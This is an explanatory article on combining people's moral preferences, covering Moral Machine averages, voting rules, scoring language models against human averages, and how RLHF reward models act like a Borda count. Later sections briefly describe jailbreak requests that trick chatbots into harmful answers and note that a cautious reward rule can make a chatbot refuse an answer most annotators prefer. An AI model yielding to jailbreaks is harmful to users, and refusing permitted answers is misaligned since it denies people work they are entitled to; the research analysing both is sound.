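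The second stage can produce surprising decisions. In severe dilemmas, the first estimated weights were +0.46 for a serious injury, −0.70 for a death and −1.87 for a severe violation of the law by the car. All else equal, a death without any violation scores −0.70, and a serious injury with a severe violation scores 0.46 − 1.87 = −1.41. A car programmed with these weights would therefore kill someone rather than seriously injure someone and break the law, although 21% of participants said that legality should never count. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, so the individual weights are unreliable, and Gros and colleagues later simplified the model.

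The simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices between two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gros and colleagues attribute this low agreement to legitimate differences in values, and describe their rule as the "central tendency" of their sample. Agreement could also be low because individuals answered inconsistently. Participants switched between options in 56% of consecutive choices, but those choices involved different dilemmas, so the switching doesn't show whether people would answer the same dilemma the same way twice.

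The sign of a pooled weight, like that of an AMCE, may not match the majority's preference. Gros and colleagues leave it to future research to model individual differences and to address whose preferences should guide a car when people disagree. They present the study as a proof of concept, and next plan to show people the rule's decisions in simulations and revise the rule based on their responses.

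### Does agreement justify a rule?

Awad and colleagues offered the three strongest preferences in their Moral Machine data only as "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", even if policymakers don't endorse them in the end (quoted in Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*). *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad described the survey's purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two of his coauthors on the survey also helped to write the voting proposal. Noothigattu and colleagues say openly that the website was originally meant to show how people decide, and that their own work began when they realised that the data could also be used to automate decisions.

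They justify the step by pointing out that philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so a programmer can't look up the right answer. They also quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's views could cancel out individual moral mistakes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) disputes this kind of reasoning. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be accurate because the ox has a true weight and people err in both directions, but averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share, such as hostility to Roma in parts of Europe.

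*The Immoral Machine* (Harris, 2019) breaks the case for using the survey into four steps. Researchers find out what the public prefers, claim that the public therefore accepts those preferences, presume that this acceptance gives moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars accordingly. Harris rejects all four. The third is the main philosophical problem, since people can agree on something wrong. But if the evidence is an AMCE, even the first step is doubtful, because a positive average effect doesn't establish that most people agree.

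Hubert Etienne objects to the voting proposal for similar reasons. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a summary of Etienne's paper, Rigley (2022) writes that the survey describes what people think but doesn't show what anyone ought to do. Visitors gave first reactions, and adding these up doesn't produce considered knowledge, because people settle moral questions by reasoning and debate. Etienne also opposes letting cars make ethical decisions at all. Rigley finds this position less convincing, and it doesn't help a programmer whose car will hit somebody whatever the software does.

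Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the survey's question is the wrong one. Visitors say what should happen in one crash, but an algorithm is a policy that applies to every crash. Someone might reasonably save a baby over an elderly person once. If every car followed that rule, Jaques argues, old people would no longer be safe in a supermarket car park, because cars would swerve into them to avoid children. Jaques is right that a policy can systematically shift danger onto one group, which nobody can see by looking at a single dilemma. The example is exaggerated, though, because the rule would matter only when a crash was unavoidable.

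The averaging method makes this problem worse because the software always picks the outcome with the higher score, however small the difference. If the average weight on youth is barely above zero, every car will spare the young whenever the groups are otherwise identical. In the driverless car population where 30% put youth first, a rule that followed the sign of the AMCE would sacrifice the old every time, against the wishes of the other 70%.

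Savulescu and colleagues accept that preferences can't set policy directly, but think Harris is wrong to call the survey useless. Moral theories conflict, and they rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who also have biases. In a democracy, public support also counts in a policy's favour. Savulescu and colleagues propose deliberation to find coherence between public attitudes and ethical principles. This would exclude prejudices and give public attitudes the most weight where reasonable people disagree.

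This is a more plausible role for survey data. Savulescu and colleagues say that an intuition gains support from being very widely held, and that the Moral Machine can measure such agreement. But an AMCE measures agreement poorly, as the previous section showed. Their process would need data on the share of people who hold each view, and preferably on why they hold it.

A decision rule would also need to account for how strongly people hold their views, because real cars face risks instead of certain deaths. A commentary in The Conversation gives the example of a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. The answer depends on how much worse people think the child's death would be. The size of the averaged weights isn't a reliable measure of this, because it partly reflects how consistently people answered. Noothigattu and colleagues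 similarly note that if people choose a young kidney patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

### Medians and randomly chosen dictators

Replacing the average with a median would stop intense minorities from outweighing majorities. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each weight separately. For the five voters, the weights on being male are 1, 1, 1, −2 and −2, so the median is 1 and the rule favours men, as most of the voters do. Making the −2s more negative would not change the median, so no individual can gain by exaggerating, though a coordinated group sometimes can. Feffer and colleagues also discuss the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, but under that rule individuals can sometimes gain by misreporting.

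Under the coordinate-wise median, a minority may lose every dispute, even when everyone is honest. This happens in the two-group model because every median equals the majority's weight.

With more than two groups, a rule based on median weights can miss a preference that everyone shares. Suppose 40% of people care only about number, 35% only about lawful crossing and 25% only about youth. Each attribute gets a weight of zero from more than half of the population, so all three medians are zero. Everyone would spare three young people crossing lawfully over one old person crossing against the signal, but the median rule would rank the two options equally.

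*Random dictatorship* avoids both problems. The researcher draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only if they are drawn, and then they get what they asked for. A 40% minority wins 40% of disputes on average.

| Rule, for groups 90° apart | Disputes the 40% minority wins | Can people gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|
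| Average of unit-length weights, honest reports | 37% | Yes |
| Average of unit-length weights, strategic reports | 0% | Already doing so |
| Majority vote on each dilemma | 0% | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | Not alone, but some groups can |
| Random dictatorship | 40% on average | No |

Economists have nonetheless found random dictatorship unattractive, because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. If a manufacturer drew one person for all its cars, the minority would have a 40% chance of winning every dispute and a 60% chance of winning none. Drawing a new person for each crash would bring the minority's share close to 40% over time. But two identical crashes could then end differently, and the victim's family would learn that the outcome had depended on the opinion of one stranger, who might be a bigot.

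Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest summarising the population as several models instead of one. This would keep groups with different priorities separate, but their theorem would no longer apply, so the researchers would have to choose a voting rule after all. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can settle conflicts of values, and recommend letting people discuss their disagreements as well as vote on them.

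## Scoring and training language models with averaged preferences

Researchers often judge the moral choices of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how closely its AMCEs match those of the Moral Machine's visitors. The human averages include people's disagreements, so a model that always sides with the majority can score worse than one that answers partly at random. Disagreement also causes problems in training. Companies train chatbots on many people's judgments, which the usual method combines by something close to the Borda count, the rule behind the AMCE.

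### Nine averages and one distance

Kazuhiro Takemoto introduced the score in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which tested GPT-4 and three other models. Takemoto described the dilemmas to each model in words, calculated nine AMCEs from its answers, and measured how far they lay from the visitors' AMCEs. If $m_k$ is the model's AMCE for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the visitors', the distance is

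$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}.$$

A model with exactly the visitors' averages scores zero.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each. Versions of GPT-4 came closest to the visitors, at distances of 0.6 to 0.8. Among models that anyone can download, larger ones tended to be closer, and two small Gemma 2 models were furthest away, at about 2.0. Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than older ones. Many models favoured the same side as the visitors but more strongly. GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans and larger groups were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the visitors, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto call such strong preferences excessive.

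A model that chose at random would have zero for all nine AMCEs, so its distance from the visitors would be about 1.1 or 1.2, depending on which published values one uses for the visitors. The median downloadable model scored 1.2. Claude 3 Opus also scored 1.2, the same as a model with no preferences, even though its choices were not random. It strongly favoured humans over pets and women over men, but unlike the visitors, it also favoured passengers, less fit people and people of lower status.

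*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) repeated the exercise with 75 models and variants, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to the visitors, especially among the smaller models. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size. Larger models may be closer partly because they understand the question better. A small model that always gives the first answer has AMCEs near zero and does no better than the coin.

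Other studies use different measures. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) put dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages and compared the models with people by the percentage of cases in which each side won. They found that few models matched people well overall, but the match was about as good in minor languages as in major ones.

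In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models whom a robot should help first in settings such as a care home or a hotel evacuation. They asked in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, and checked whether the differences in the models' preferences between countries followed the same order as in the Moral Machine data. The models' answers tracked human preferences nearly twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese.

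### The consistent model loses

Suppose that 75% of people always spare the young and 25% always spare the old. In a mirrored design, the human AMCE of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Four models would score as follows on this attribute alone.

| How the model answers | AMCE | Distance from people | Chance of agreeing with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spares the young | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75% |
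| Spares the young 75% of the time, at random | 0.50 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Always spares the old | −1.00 | 1.50 | 25% |

The model with the perfect score agrees with people less often than the model that always makes the majority's choice, which scores no better than a coin flip. People would also score badly. Each person has an individual effect of 1 or −1, so three-quarters of them would tie with the coin flip and the rest would score far worse.

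With all nine attributes, the penalty for consistency can be larger. A model could always decide by the six character attributes, sparing the sides that visitors favoured on average: humans, larger groups, the young, the fit, women and people of higher status. Its AMCEs would be 1 on those attributes and zero on the other three, which would put it 1.6 or 1.7 from the visitors, much farther than the coin.

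Ng and Kasneci's comparison of countries has a similar problem. People in all four countries favour the larger group on average, though more strongly in the United States than in Japan. A robot that helped three residents before one everywhere would follow the average preference in every country, yet the audit would count its uniformity as a failure. Ng and Kasneci did find that models often prioritised the larger group so consistently that differences between countries disappeared.

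### Similarity is not a standard

Researchers can reply that the distance describes how similar a model is to people, not what it should do. Takemoto states that the distance measures how closely a model matches the visitors' aggregate preferences rather than a universal moral standard. Jin and colleagues likewise say that the human answers are descriptive and don't prescribe how systems should act.

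This is a good defence of the measurement, but the same papers go further. Jin and colleagues call the human answers the "ground truth for alignment". After ranking models by distance, bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions", which doesn't follow from a measure of similarity. The distance also doesn't show that GPT-4's preference for saving more lives is excessive. Visitors sometimes sacrificed the larger group, and a model that never does so may be wrong, but showing that would take a separate argument.

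The distance also doesn't show whether a model answers the same dilemma consistently. A model with an AMCE of 0.50 for youth might have a 75% chance of sparing the young in every dilemma, or it might always spare the old in one particular quarter of the dilemmas and the young in the rest. Jin and colleagues set the models' "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so only the second kind of variation should remain. In their tests, bin Ahmad and Takemoto left it at each model's default. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of variation by repeating questions, as they can with people, and Ng and Kasneci asked each version of each question 100 times.

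*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) avoids averaging over dilemmas. For each dilemma, it compares the proportion of people who judged an action acceptable with the proportion of a model's repeated answers that did. A model still scores best by copying the human split, which mixes disagreement between people with indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) separates the two by letting respondents say they are undecided. People often did so when the considerations were closely balanced, but language models very rarely did.

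A language model that simulates a population should vary its answers where people disagree, but there is no obvious reason for a model that advises people to tell three users to spare the young and a fourth who asks the same question to spare the old.

There is a better argument for randomness in a model that makes decisions for everyone. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, gives nobody a reason to lie about their own, and it would also spare the young in 75% of these dilemmas. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a single model can reproduce random dictatorship's expected effect on everyone's welfare, to any desired accuracy, if each person values outcomes by a weighted sum of their features. But a lottery over who dies would still need to be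 justified, and a small AMCE distance is poor evidence that a model runs a fair one, because the model could match all nine averages while treating particular kinds of dilemma in ways that hardly anybody would accept.

### How reward models combine judgments

Companies commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give each response a score, and the company then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the same logit formula as Acharya and colleagues, in which response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)})$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their scores. Unlike their version, this one doesn't account for who made the choice.

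In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean differences between annotators that are missing from the reward model's input. They prove that when such differences exist, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the probability that an annotator prefers a response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

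The proof is short. When the scores fit the choices as well as possible, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that several others rediscovered it.

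For example, suppose a chatbot can give a direct answer (A), an answer with warnings (B) or a refusal (C). Three of five annotators rank them A, B, C. The other two think the direct answer is dangerous and rank them B, C, A.

| Contest | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

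The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. With C's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority of annotators prefer A to both alternatives.

The next stage of training can magnify a small lead. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B beforehand, and training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{10r}$, it ends up giving B about 21 times as often as A. Training that strongly favours high scores removes the disagreement that a model must reproduce to do well on the distance score, and here it does so in favour of the smaller group.

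The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely and annotators assigned without regard to the pair. Halpern and colleagues show that the result still holds when some responses come up more often than others, provided the win rates are weighted by how often each response appears. The win rates then depend on the mix of responses, much as the AMCE depends on the profile distribution. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can change the ranking. In the example, if the candidates included four paraphrases of A, and annotators split evenly between them, A's average win rate would be 54% and B's 52%, which would move A into first place without any change in annotators' preferences.

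The theorem also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models can't, because they calculate every score with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the reward model can score one response above another that every annotator prefers. The Borda count would never do that, so real training only approximates the ideal case the theorem describes.

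Some companies take a majority vote on each pair before training. Under the same ideal conditions, this ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, which is called the Copeland rule, and A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training objective amounts to a rule for collective decisions, even if its designers don't think of it as one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that designers should first decide what role annotators' judgments play. Combining answers makes sense if annotators supply evidence about a fact, but if they are voting on what the chatbot should do, the designers need to defend the voting rule.

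The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the reward model learns to favor responses that leave it out. If 80% of users lose one unit of welfare from seeing the information and 20% gain twenty, including it would raise average welfare by 3.2 units. But the comparisons record only which response each user preferred, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average welfare from such data.

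### Recording disagreement instead of averaging it

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*. The reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, it learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

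where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The other version learns the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. It could describe the three responses perfectly by giving A a score of 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, B a score of 2 and C a score of 1. These scores reproduce all three contests and show that A is the divisive response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They didn't give the reward model labels showing which standard applied to each pair. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. A designer could take the drop as a warning that the data mixed different standards.

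An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of "jailbreaks", requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The two distributional versions did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered their rates to 20% and 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Caution makes sense when the low scores come from a safety standard, but it lets a small minority block an answer when they come from people with different values. In the example, A's lowest score is 0, so a cautious chatbot would refuse rather than give the answer that 60% of annotators like best.

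The method also doesn't show which people disagree, because it estimates each response's distribution separately. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, with one comparison per annotator, researchers can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per annotator, researchers can identify the mix of preferences under certain conditions.

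Later methods differ in how they handle disagreement. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimate how beliefs vary within a group and train a model to reproduce that variation. In tests with artificial opinions and film reviews, their method matched the variation more closely than a standard method did. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also review, instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in direct comparisons. In the example, it would always choose A. It would mix responses only if the majority preferences formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

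### Simulated respondents in conjoint surveys

Some researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents, and they do want the models to copy human disagreement. They describe a person to the model, such as a college-educated 35-year-old man in California, and ask it to answer as that person would.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* tested this on six published conjoint studies with 13 setups, on subjects such as immigration, housing and women in politics. The researchers used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each original respondent, they created a simulated one with the same recorded traits and showed it the same pairs of profiles.

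| What the researchers compared | How well the simulation matched people |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appeared in chosen profiles | Passed in all 13 setups with all five models |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually agreed for about 70% of levels or more |
| Size of the AMCEs | Typical error often above 0.05, the median size of a published AMCE |
| Complete profiles chosen | Differed detectably in 121 of 165 runs (73.3%) |
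| Each person's choices | Failed in every setup where they could test it |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a survey draws young and old profiles independently and with equal chances. If people always choose the young, 75% of the chosen profiles will be young, compared with 50% if people toss a coin. On the main scale the researchers used, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, these two populations are 0.18 apart. The threshold for passing was 0.3, so coin-tossers could pass as people who always choose the young.

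Matching the AMCEs is a harder test, and the simulation did well on it in some studies. For a survey on global climate agreements, the simulated effects nearly always had the right direction and correlated strongly with the human ones. But their sizes were often badly wrong, and each of the five models chose a mix of complete profiles that was detectably different from the mix people chose. This survey had far more answers per profile than the others, which made differences easier to detect. In the other surveys, some runs may have passed only because there was too little data to detect a difference.

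A model could match the average effects without predicting individual choices accurately. No model reached the researchers' required score of 0.7 on a measure close to the proportion of choices predicted correctly. People's inconsistency makes that score hard to reach, but not impossible. If respondents answer against their own preferences about 15% of the time, as Clayton and colleagues' figures suggest, a simulation given everyone's preferences would still predict about 85% of their choices. The models also estimated differences between subgroups less accurately than overall effects, and switching to another model often changed the estimates by more than the sampling error.

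*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that simulated respondents can match the real answer rates on every question and still combine answers in ways that no real respondent does. It proposes measuring how close each real respondent is to the nearest simulated one, then comparing the result with what a second sample of real people would give. This check could catch a simulation that replaced people who each follow a different fixed rule with identical people who weigh every factor.

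The conjoint test used fast, affordable models and left out those that reason at length, so stronger models may do better. But the models may have seen the published results of all six studies during training, in which case their averages would be less accurate for a new survey. The researchers suggest running future simulations alongside the human survey, before its results are public.
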